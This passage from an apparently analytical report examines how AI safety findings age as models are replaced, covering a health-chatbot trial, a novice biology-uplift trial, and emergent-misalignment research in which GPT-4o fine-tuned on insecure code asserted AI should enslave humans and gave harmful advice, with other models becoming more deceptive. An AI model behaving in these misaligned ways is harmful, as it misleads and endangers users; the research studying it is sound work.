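OpenAI replied, according to The Star, that the models now behind ChatGPT are significantly better at answering health questions than the tested model, which it had phased out. A spokesperson cited internal data showing fewer hallucinations and fewer errors in potentially urgent situations. The company also said current models are roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

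Phasing out a model does not show that its successor behaves differently, but OpenAI's figure on follow-up questions is relevant evidence. Participants often left out important symptoms, and a chatbot that asks for them could make up for that. However, a sixfold increase is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since it could mean a rise from 2% of conversations to 12%, or from 10% to 60%. The figure also does not show whether the models ask for the right facts, or whether people then make better decisions.

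Two of the trial's authors answered the objection. Rebecca Payne, the general practitioner who led the medical side, wrote in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of patient triage with newer versions of the models suggest the same problems remain, but she did not name the studies. Mahdi told Science News that the models in the trial were already so accurate that it would have been difficult to improve their medical knowledge, and that "the problem was interaction with people".

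Mahdi's argument is convincing for the diagnosis. The models alone missed only 5.1% of conditions, and accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points when people used them. More medical knowledge could hardly have closed that gap. His argument is weaker for the course of action, where the models alone chose wrongly in nearly 44% of cases and accuracy fell by only about another 12 points when people were involved. A newer model that judged urgency better could improve this result considerably, even if people used it in the same way. The trial's findings could therefore become outdated sooner on the choice of action, which matters more for patient safety because someone who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to know the name of the condition.

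The researchers' statement that none of the tested models was ready for direct patient care is about three named systems, so it remains correct as newer models are released. Payne's comment in the press release that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician" is about AI in general, so it needs evidence from later models.

### What people do and what the chatbot could do about it

Bean and colleagues found that participants often did not know what information the chatbot needed. The chatbots gave very different answers to slightly different questions and mixed good advice with bad, which participants struggled to tell apart. The chatbots often named the right condition at some point, but by the end of the conversation the participant had forgotten it, overlooked it or stopped considering it.

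The participants' share of the blame for the failure is uncertain. Axios attributes the wrong advice mostly to how the participants asked, whereas The Star reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to be user error. Reuters reports that the team studied around 30 conversations in detail. If the estimate of one half comes from those 30, its margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so user error could account for a third to two thirds of the mistakes.

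Even this division between human and machine error is unclear. In the trial's most quoted example, two participants described the same bleeding on the brain to GPT-4o. One mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. The other wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly told them to go to the emergency room. The sudden onset matters for the diagnosis, and the first participant left it out. The messages therefore differed in more than wording, although Andrew Bean, the lead author, took the example as a sign that very small words can make very big differences. We can call the wrong advice a user error because the first participant omitted the sudden onset, or a model error because GPT-4o did not ask about it.

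People will probably leave out such facts with later models than GPT-4o too. Patients did so long before chatbots existed, which is why doctors learn to question them. The harm from an omission depends much more on the product than the tendency to omit facts does.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, examined how newer models handle incomplete descriptions. They wrote four cases in which the patient's first message is vague and sounds harmless. In one, the patient reports vomiting and blames food poisoning. In July 2026 they ran each case once on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 8 of the 12 first replies, the model asked at least three questions relevant to how urgent the case was, which fits OpenAI's statement that its models now ask more. But in 9 of the 12, the model gave self-care advice before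 the patient had answered anything. The patient in the vomiting case had diabetes and had skipped insulin, but none of the three models asked at the start about chronic illness or regular medicines.

The researchers then added a short general instruction to ask first and advise later. With it, none of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered, and all contained at least three relevant questions, but only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medicines. A developer could quickly change the order of a conversation, but getting a model to ask for the decisive fact seems harder. Four cases are too few to estimate how often either happens, and no patients took part.

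### The search for a repeat with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford comparison with newer models. Newsmax reports that the Oxford team plans similar studies over time and in other countries and languages. Other researchers have run trials with real people, but on different questions.

*SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned participants to five versions of an agent built on Google's Gemini, ranging from a structured interview based on standard medical history questions to a fully flexible conversation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) invited 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. It compared a chatbot with minimal instructions against two versions of an agent that guided people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better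 suited to the individual patient than the chatbot's, and rated medical safety similarly high in all groups. Participants who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask.

These results give some support to the idea that a chatbot can compensate for what people leave out. But every group in both trials used some form of chatbot, so neither trial can show whether people do better with a chatbot than without. Feeling prepared is also a weaker outcome than choosing correctly, because people can feel prepared and still choose wrongly. Choosing correctly was the Oxford participants' main difficulty.

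Tests without lay participants partly support Payne's statement that problems remain. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, a newer OpenAI product, underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that GPT-5.5 and two other models still underestimated the urgency of some respiratory problems, although GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers more often than the other two. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined consumer health AI without human participants and reports that the test itself can account for part of such failure rates.

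These tests concern the judgement that the models alone got wrong in 44% of the Oxford cases. We learn little from them about the much larger loss when people became involved. Having a model play the patient is not an adequate substitute either. The Oxford team tried this, and according to Blackburn, the chatbots did far better with simulated patients than with real ones.

The transcripts from the trial can help because they record what real people wrote. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), other researchers had two raters assess the chatbots' communication skills in 12 of the 1,800 conversations. Researchers could also run a bridging test by sending the participants' opening messages to a newer model and counting how often it asks for the missing symptom. They could not replay the later messages, because participants would have replied differently if the model had asked different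 questions. They would need new participants to find out how conversations with the newer model end.

### A trial of laboratory skills

The Oxford trial concerned harm from bad advice. Other safety researchers worry that models will give good advice to people who would misuse it, such as a novice who wants to make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used harmless materials to test whether language models help beginners with the laboratory skills involved.

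The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks from June to August 2025, the participants worked on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions, with no one teaching them the techniques. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

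The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from significant, and two more successes in the language-model group would have reversed the order. That group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of these differences was significant.

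So few participants finished that the trial provided little evidence on its main question. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rates that occurred, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore combined the data from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that language models made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Some benefit was more likely than none, but the interval also includes a reduction in success. Participants with language models also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

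Some of the obstacles came from the models. In the DNA assembly task, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools make fewer such errors. Other obstacles came from the difficulty of learning manual work from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and 40% of the language-model group never uploaded a picture to the model. This second kind of obstacle may last longer, but not indefinitely, since people are getting more used to these tools and developers are changing how the tools work.

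The team reported its results on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. The paper's title dates the findings to "mid-2025". The team also warns against using the result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. No follow-up trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, although the models on the market have changed several times.

### Why a null result ages differently from a demonstrated harm

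A null result means that researchers did not detect an effect, but there may still have been one, and the biology trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The paper had this weakness when it came out. Publication lag adds another, because a null result for one model does not rule out an effect from its successor.

If the trial had instead shown that language models tripled the number of novices who completed the core tasks, that finding would have remained informative after every new release. A more capable model would presumably help at least as much, unless the developer had made it refuse, and anyone who claimed that the danger had gone away would bear the burden of proof. With a null result, a single better model can make the conclusion wrong, and only a new trial would reveal it.

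The Oxford trial does not fit this pattern, because the harm it demonstrated came from failures. A more capable chatbot, or one that asks more questions, could reduce such harm. How a finding ages therefore depends on whether AI progress tends to increase or decrease the risk.

| Kind of risk | If the trial demonstrated harm | If the trial found no clear harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that grows with capability, such as help with dangerous laboratory work | Probably applies to stronger models too, unless safeguards prevent it | Can become wrong with the next stronger model |
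| Harm from mistakes, such as poor health advice | May no longer apply if the developer has fixed the fault | More likely to hold, although an update can introduce a new fault |

The tendencies in the table have exceptions. Newer models do not always make fewer mistakes. As described above, GPT-5.1 gave more harmful answers about self-harm than GPT-5 did. More capable models also do not always pose a greater risk to the public. Hong and colleagues gave their participants models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so an ordinary user of the same products might have received less help. A later model with stricter filters could be more capable but less useful to a novice with bad intentions.

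Policymakers who rely on an old demonstration of a harm that developers have since fixed may restrict a useful product for longer than necessary, while those who rely on an old null result about biological weapons may leave out a safeguard that has become necessary. The second mistake could do far more harm and be much harder to reverse, which is a good reason to repeat studies with null results about severe risks first. Hong and colleagues likewise argue that biosecurity policy needs continuing tests with people and cannot rely on a fixed judgement about current models.

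### Trials designed for changing models

In the BMJ in 2000, Richard Lilford and colleagues proposed tracker trials for medical technologies that are still changing. Researchers start assigning patients at random early on and follow the technology as it develops. They add new versions to the trial, drop those that do badly and report results along the way.

If the Oxford study had been a tracker trial, it would have continued after 2024. Each new participant would have used either the current version of ChatGPT or their usual sources. GPT-5 would have replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and GPT-5.2 would have followed later. By February 2026, the team could have answered Roose with data on newer models.

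The price is statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose that 35% of chatbot users and 42% of the control group identify the condition. With n people in each group, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √[(0.35 × 0.65 + 0.42 × 0.58) / n].

With 600 people per group, the margin of error is 5.5 percentage points, so a seven-point difference is statistically significant. If the same 1,200 people are spread evenly over three successive versions of ChatGPT, each version has only 200 users and 200 controls. The margin for each version rises to 9.5 points, and a seven-point difference is no longer significant. The margin for comparing the effects of two versions is about 13 points. The team would need three times as many people to keep the 5.5-point margin for each version. Testing each version separately at the usual 5% level would also raise the chance of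 at least one false positive to about 14%.

The team could not save money by reusing the control group from 2024, because the control condition, an ordinary internet search, had also changed by 2026. Most people in that group used search engines, which now often show answers written by AI. Hong and colleagues had to block these answers to keep language models out of their control group.

Their biology trial already added new models while it was running, as a tracker trial would. Participants got access to GPT-5 on the day of its release and to Claude Opus 4.1 eleven days later. The result therefore reflects what the best available models offered that summer rather than any single model. But participants had GPT-5 for only about the last 12 of the 39 sessions, after weeks of practice, so the trial cannot show whether GPT-5 helped more than the earlier models.

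In 2015, David Mohr and colleagues proposed trials of intervention principles for health apps and other treatments delivered by software. Researchers state in advance which principle they are testing and why it should work. They may then improve the software during the trial as long as it still follows the principle.

The Oxford study could have tested the principle that a chatbot should ask for missing symptoms before giving advice. One group would have used a chatbot with this instruction and another the same chatbot without it, and the researchers would have replaced the model in both groups whenever a newer version came out. The result would have been directly relevant to the design of later chatbots. To learn whether people are better off with a search engine, the team would also have had to keep the original control group. Adding this third group would have reduced each group to 400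 of the 1,200 participants and raised the margin of error from 5.5 to 6.7 points.

The benefit of asking first becomes harder to detect if newer models adopt the principle by default. Suppose that asking first raises the share of correct answers from 35% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the researchers need about 370 people per group. If the ordinary chatbot already asks first in half of its conversations, the difference between the groups shrinks from ten points to about five, and the number of people needed roughly quadruples. The trial could then end with a null result because developers had already adopted the practice it was testing.

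Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers could either name the newest available model when they register the protocol and then adapt, or design the trial so that the model is a replaceable component and not the object of study. Naming the newest model at registration would hardly have helped the Oxford team, whose models were state of the art when participants used them. Treating the model as replaceable would have helped more, because the team could have kept the scenarios, questions and scoring and run a second round with GPT-5 in the autumn of 2025, before the article was published.

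A second round with 150 chatbot users and 150 new controls would have had a margin of error of about 11 points. That would have been enough to detect whether a seven-point disadvantage had become a 15-point advantage, but not whether it had merely disappeared. The researchers would also have had to decide in advance whether to pool the two rounds. A pooled figure would be more precise, but it would average results from different models, as the reviews that combine several versions of GPT-4 do.

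## Experiments on mechanisms, and models that can be re-run

Prompt tests and trials measure how often something goes wrong, while other safety researchers look for the cause. They change one thing about a model, usually its training data, and compare the result with a copy they changed in a harmless way. Findings about mechanisms seem likely to outlast failure rates because developers build each new model in much the same way as the last, but Iacono rates their durability as variable. Research on emergent misalignment offers a way to check, because many teams have looked for the effect in newer models since researchers first reported it in GPT-4o.

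### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each request was paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, asserting that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology and giving users harmful advice. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

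The team trained three kinds of control model: one on secure code, one to comply with harmful requests, and one on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it, for example to teach a class. None of them misbehaved in a similar way. The third control is the most informative because only the user's request differed, so insecure code alone cannot be the cause. Betley and colleagues hypothesize that the model picks up on the apparent intent behind the code.

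### From preprint to journal article

The preprint came out in February 2025. *Nature* received the manuscript on 18 April, accepted it on 19 November and published it on 14 January 2026. By then GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT 30 days after publication, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*.

Here the delay made the study stronger. The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that one reviewer doubted how general the effect was. Most of the evidence came from GPT-4o, and the other models gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. During review, the team repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1, then the newest OpenAI model that outsiders could fine-tune, and got misaligned answers about half the time. They also showed that the effect in GPT-4o did not depend on a high sampling temperature.

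The article presents three more experiments as additions to the team's earlier work, although the reviewers had already seen them in the first submission. In one, the team trained GPT-4o to continue sequences full of numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The model became misaligned too, mostly when questions were formatted like the training data. During review the authors added two controls with harmless number sequences, which did not cause misalignment. Another experiment followed an open-weight model through its training, and the third tested a base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or behave safely.

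The repeat with GPT-4.1 was in effect a bridging test, and its result supports the distinction between causes and rates. The causal finding held in the newer model, but the rate rose from about 20% to about 50%. The rate also varied with the questions put to the same model. GPT-4o's rate was 6% on the 48 questions fixed in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). Betley and colleagues told the reviewers that the exact figure matters little because it depends on the model and the prompt.

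The reviewer also wanted direct evidence from subject areas other than code. The editor allowed the authors to cite other teams' studies instead of running their own. Those studies existed only because the preprint had been public for months.

### Confirmation and limits

Other teams soon produced the same effect with training data other than code. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless extreme-sports tips led to misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In GPT-4.1, harmful advice on medicine, law and security led to misaligned answers 40% to 51% of the time.

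In one of the largest replications, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code, with a secure-code control for each. They tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences instead of eight questions, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the completions. One of the sentences was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of their training runs. Three others did in one run, and the remaining seven showed no significant effect.

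All 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned by the same measure. Many of the unfinished sentences concern harm and safety, as does bad medical advice, which makes this result less surprising. Only seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate test. The effect is therefore real and not confined to OpenAI's models, but with insecure code it seems reliable only in some very large models.

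A related null result held for code but not for other subjects. According to one reviewer's summary of the original manuscript, the effect did not appear when researchers only showed a model examples of insecure code in the prompt, without training it. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a later study in which examples of bad advice on medicine or security were enough to cause misalignment 2% to 17% of the time. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the way the examples are presented also matters. Its researchers gave models the same harmful financial advice either as demonstrations of how an assistant answers or as documents. With the demonstrations, 32.4% of scored answers were misaligned, compared with 0.7% with the documents. The results for sports advice were almost the same.

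Researchers agree less on what happens inside the models. Researchers at OpenAI found internal features that became stronger during the harmful training, including one they called a "toxic persona", and could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by adjusting them. Another team found similar patterns of internal activity in models it had fine-tuned separately, and used a pattern from one model to suppress misbehaviour in another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that this does not show that the same components are responsible in each model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the harmful training could predict how well aligned its answers were afterwards. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. Most of this work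 requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders could not have done it on GPT-4o.

### A regularity that did not carry over

Betley and colleagues also reported that the effect was nearly absent in weaker models, stronger in GPT-4o and strongest in GPT-4.1, which suggested to them that it was clearest in the most recent models. They cite another team that found higher rates in larger models, except in Google's Gemma family. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the strength of the effect correlated with model size, at 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. If this pattern held in general, each new generation of models would be more vulnerable than the last.

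Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, did not find it. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, leaving out test items on the subject of the training data. Because some models already misbehaved often, they expressed each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

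shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

The table gives the average shift for each model, where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model misbehaves every time.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 14 | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 0.079 |
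| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 |

The rank correlation between size and shift in this table is about −0.1, so size barely predicts how vulnerable these models are. The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, changed least, the opposite of what the earlier pattern would predict.

This does not refute the correlation that Schreiber and Goldstein found. Models with more than 200 billion parameters account for most of their correlation, and Domingues and colleagues tested none larger than 70 billion. They also trained each combination only once. The result for Qwen3.8 may be due to the fine-tuning method, which left part of the mechanism unchanged in 48 of the model's 64 layers. Gemma 4 also became more deceptive. Its shift for deception alone was 0.425, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 71% of answers. The study does show that nobody can assume a newer or larger model is more vulnerable.

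The causal finding held up better than the findings about model size and release date because it came from a controlled experiment. Researchers changed the training data and kept the rest the same, and others repeated the experiment in several model families. Nobody had manipulated size or release date. GPT-4.1 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides being newer, and large models differ from small ones in more than size. How well the causal finding holds up also depends on how it is worded. All the studies above are consistent with the claim that training on insecure code can cause broad misbehaviour in some models, but the claim that it generally does so is false for most of the open-weight models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested.

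A controlled experiment in one model family can still mislead, as research on early stopping shows. Betley and colleagues checked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model every ten training steps. They concluded that stopping early would not be a simple fix, because broad misbehaviour began while the model was still improving at the task. Schreiber and Goldstein tested more models and concluded the opposite. In five of the seven training runs that led to misalignment, stopping before it appeared would have kept at least 90% of what the model had learned.

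The disagreement may be partly due to different measurements. Schreiber and Goldstein count a model as safe if it does not differ significantly from its control. Betley and colleagues also tracked the probability of misaligned answers, which can rise before the model gives such answers. Early stopping also worked better in some models than in others. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour, DeepSeek-V3.1 with early stopping did about as well as its control, but Qwen3-235B with early stopping behaved like the fully trained version.

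A poorly matched comparison can also produce a false result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately. The researchers then found that differences in answer length explained most of this effect. After they matched the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

### Why access to the exact model matters

When researchers repeat an experiment on a successor model and find nothing, either the original finding was wrong or the new model is different. To find out which, they need to run the experiment again on the original model. Anyone who kept a copy of an open-weight model can do this, but researchers can re-run a closed model only as long as its developer allows it.

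In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, a model for writing code that about a hundred papers had used. After protests, the company let researchers apply for continued access.

Developers now give more notice. The table lists four retirements from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, including one announced on 23 November 2026. Each model's age is counted from the date in its snapshot name.

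| Model | Notice given | Retirement | Days of notice | Age at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 | 12 months |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 December 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 62 | 16 months |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 60 | 25 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 | 15 months |

Two months is enough time to repeat a prompt test that is ready to run, but not for someone who first reads about the test in a journal. *Nature* published the paper by Betley and colleagues nine months after receiving it. If a study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had taken nine months from its first test to publication, readers would have had at most three months to repeat it.

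OpenAI's notice periods vary by product. It announced GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT only 15 days ahead but left the model in its API at the time. OpenAI said in an email, relayed in the post *Deprecation notice* on its developer forum, that it would shut down a set of older API models over three to six months, beginning on 23 July 2026.

To study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, researchers must be able to train the model as well as prompt it. OpenAI is ending that option. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, from 2 July 2026, less than six months after the *Nature* article appeared, customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer create new ones. Active customers lose the option on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models, including any misaligned versions of GPT-4o that researchers still have, will keep working until OpenAI shuts down the model they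 are based on.

Microsoft offers a little more time. It planned to allow training of the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which Schreiber and Goldstein used, on its cloud service until at least the end of September 2026, and to keep the resulting models running until 31 March 2027. But customers had to start fine-tuning there by 31 March 2026, so a team that now wants to check the best-known result on emergent misalignment in the original model is probably too late unless it already has an account.

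Researchers can also lose the tools they used for a test. OpenAI's service for building and running evaluations is now read-only, and the company plans to close it on 30 November 2026. Anyone who kept prompts and scoring rules only there will have to move them to other software.

### Preserved weights and research access

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its models, the parameters needed to run them again. It repeated the commitment in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, after retiring that model in January 2026. In the update, the company says it retires models because keeping them available to the public is costly and complex, and it lists "limitations on research" among the disadvantages of retiring them.

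The commitment prevents an irreversible loss. If a court or research team needs to know in 2030 how a 2025 model behaved, Anthropic will at least have the means to find out. But preserved weights are useful to outsiders only if the company runs the model for them or lets them run it. To reproduce what users saw, Anthropic would also have to preserve the system prompt, safety filters and other parts of the product around the model.

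Detailed proposals for access to retired closed models are hard to find. The Codex episode is one precedent, in which researchers apply for access and the developer decides. This costs less than serving the public, but a company could turn down critics. A developer could instead run submitted tests on the old model and return the answers. That would be enough for prompt tests, though outsiders would have to trust that the company had used the right version and settings. Researchers studying mechanisms would need to train the model or inspect its internals.

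Publishing the weights of retired models would solve all of these problems, but nobody could reverse it, and the experiments on emergent misalignment show how little training it can take to make a well-behaved model dangerous. As a compromise, developers could let approved researchers work with the weights on the developers' computers. Schreiber and Goldstein make the more modest request that, for models still on sale, developers give customers the intermediate versions saved during fine-tuning, so that customers can check when misbehaviour begins.

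### Repeatability and relevance

Researchers could avoid the problem by working only with open-weight models, but then their results may not apply to the products most people use. In research on emergent misalignment, for example, Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code had no consistent effect in any open-weight model below 200 billion parameters. A team that used only small open-weight models could have repeated the experiment for years without finding a consistent effect, while GPT-4o, in a product with hundreds of millions of users, was vulnerable.

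Closed models also limit which experiments researchers can run. Schreiber and Goldstein could not test early stopping on GPT-4o because OpenAI does not provide the intermediate versions. Instead, they trained GPT-4o at 3% of the usual learning rate, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance. However, they could not track when the misbehaviour began, which they had done with the open-weight models.

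Large open-weight models are a partial solution. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the effect more strongly than GPT-4o, and anyone may keep a copy. However, it has 671 billion parameters, and few university groups have the hardware to run it, let alone train it. Even a model of this size cannot stand in for a particular closed product. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), a study of a different problem, language models traded with each other by email, and the share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% depending on the model. Versions within the same family differed much more than family averages did, though averaging exaggerates this contrast by evening out differences between versions. Still, if one version of a model is a poor guide to the next version's rate, a model from another company is unlikely to be a better one.

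The most sensible approach is to establish the mechanism in an open-weight model, where others can check each step, and then test whether it also occurs in a closed product while that product is available. Betley and colleagues did something similar when they demonstrated the effect in GPT-4o and used an open-weight Qwen model to study how it develops during training. Once GPT-4o is gone, other researchers can still repeat the Qwen experiments, but the GPT-4o results will only be a record of how that model behaved when it was tested.

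Even an open-weight experiment may not be fully repeatable, because the model that scores the answers can become unavailable too. Betley and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge how harmful each answer was. Schreiber and Goldstein used Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had promised to keep available only until 15 October 2026. When they had GPT-4.1 mini score 100 of the same answers, the two scorers agreed only moderately. A future team could therefore get a different rate from the same open-weight model and prompts because it had to use a different scorer. Domingues and colleagues reduced this risk by having two models score every answer, one of them an open-weight version of Llama. If researchers publish all the answers, a later team can score the old and new ones with the same model and compare them fairly.

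## Preprints, expedited review and rapid reports

If researchers published while the tested model was still on sale, others would have time to repeat the work, and users could act on the findings. Authors can post a manuscript online as a preprint before peer review. A journal can speed up its review, or an organisation can bypass journals and publish its own report. Each option shortens publication lag but reduces checking or independence, and none changes which model the researchers tested.

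### Preprints

In Iacono's collection, the newest tested model was a median of 56 days old in the 14 preprints and 395 days old in the 25 journal articles. Slow journal publication probably explains only part of the 339-day difference. Manganaro found a median wait of 199 days between preprint and journal article. Subtracting that from 395 leaves 196 days, still more than three times the figure for preprints. The calculation is rough, because Manganaro studied biomedical papers and Iacono chose his records by hand. But it suggests that authors who post preprints also test newer models or write up their results faster.

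Posting a preprint shortens only the delay between testing and publication. Three of the preprints in Iacono's collection appeared on 15 July 2026, six days after OpenAI released GPT-5.6. The newest model tested in each was 455 to 722 days old, released between July 2024 and April 2025. Even if the researchers had done all the testing, writing and posting that same day, these models would have been more than a year old, so current results would have required testing a newer model.

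According to Iacono, authors added fairly recent models to several of the journal articles during revision, so an article can be more current than a preprint posted in the same week. Fast publication after acceptance helps little if the earlier stages were slow. One journal published a paper three days after accepting it, but the newest model in the paper was by then about 287 days old.

In the PubMed audit, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 15.6% of preprints studied only discontinued model families, compared with 62.1% of randomised trials. This is weaker evidence for preprints than it appears, because it compares a way of publishing with a type of study. None of the records from preprint servers had a randomised, controlled or prospective design, so they all reported quicker kinds of research. Only 36.2% of preprints named a model family in the title or abstract, against 69.0% of trials,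 and the audit could not date the models in the rest. The audit's treatment of the name "ChatGPT" also probably inflates the 62.1% figure for trials.

GPT-4o was almost a year old when the preprint of the Oxford health-advice trial came out in late April 2025, and 21 months old when the journal article appeared. The preprint gave readers the same result more than nine months earlier, while GPT-4o was still ChatGPT's default model.

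### A preprint that changed

Preprints contain results that reviewers have not checked and the authors may still revise. One example is Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of publication lag. The first version, dated April 2026, went public on 5 May, and in September they posted a revised version based on the same 18,574 papers.

| Result | First version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Median capability gap | 10.85 points | 10.45 points |
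| Widening of the gap per year | 5.53 points | 4.07 points |
| Gap to a stronger model in the same family | 12.63 points | 12.63 points |
| Abstracts with a class-level claim | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Papers with all the faults counted, strict definition | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| Same, looser definition | 38.3% | 36.8% |
| Share of the gap within the time peer review takes | About a quarter | No estimate |

Most of the figures hardly changed, but the yearly widening fell by about a quarter. The new estimate lies far outside the first version's 95% confidence interval of 5.03 to 5.83. Both versions used the same papers, so the change must have come from the analysis. A confidence interval allows for chance in the selection of papers, but not for later changes in how the authors process them.

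The last row matters most for anyone deciding whether faster publication would help. The first abstract said that peer review delay would explain about a quarter of the gap, so a reader could have concluded that even instant publication would leave most of it. The September abstract no longer contains this split. Gringras and Salahshoor now write that outside figures for publication delay cannot by themselves show how much of the gap the delay causes. The original split may be roughly right, but the analysis did not establish it.

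Someone who relied on the first version over the summer would have been right that the gap was widening but wrong about how fast, and would have lacked good evidence about the cause. But the authors corrected the figures within about four months, which is less time than many journals take to publish a paper. There is still a risk that people will cite the preprint by title alone. The content under that title can change, as the model behind a floating label can, so a careful citation needs the version number or date.

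Peer review left the Oxford trial's main percentages unchanged but considerably strengthened the evidence for emergent misalignment. These two cases don't establish how often review changes a safety study's conclusions, and nobody seems to have counted this for safety re-tests.

### Expedited review: the ChatGPT Health study

A journal can also shorten the wait while keeping peer review. On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that gives health guidance and advises people how urgently to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it from 9 to 11 January for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). *Nature Medicine* published the study on 23 February, 43 days after the last test and 47 days after the launch. In the press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Mount Sinai, the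 researchers' institution, reported that the journal had fast-tracked the paper and described the study as the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

The researchers wrote 30 patient scenarios in two versions each, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles to care, and whether the patient repeated someone's false reassurance or false alarm. This gave 16 variants of each version and 960 answers in total. For every case, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three physicians had decided beforehand which level was correct, or which two adjacent levels were acceptable.

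In the cases with a single correct level of urgency, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale. It chose correctly in 93.0% of cases that could wait for weeks and 76.9% of those that needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It was correct in 35.2% of cases where the patient could stay at home and 48.4% of emergencies. The other 33 of the 64 emergency answers told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

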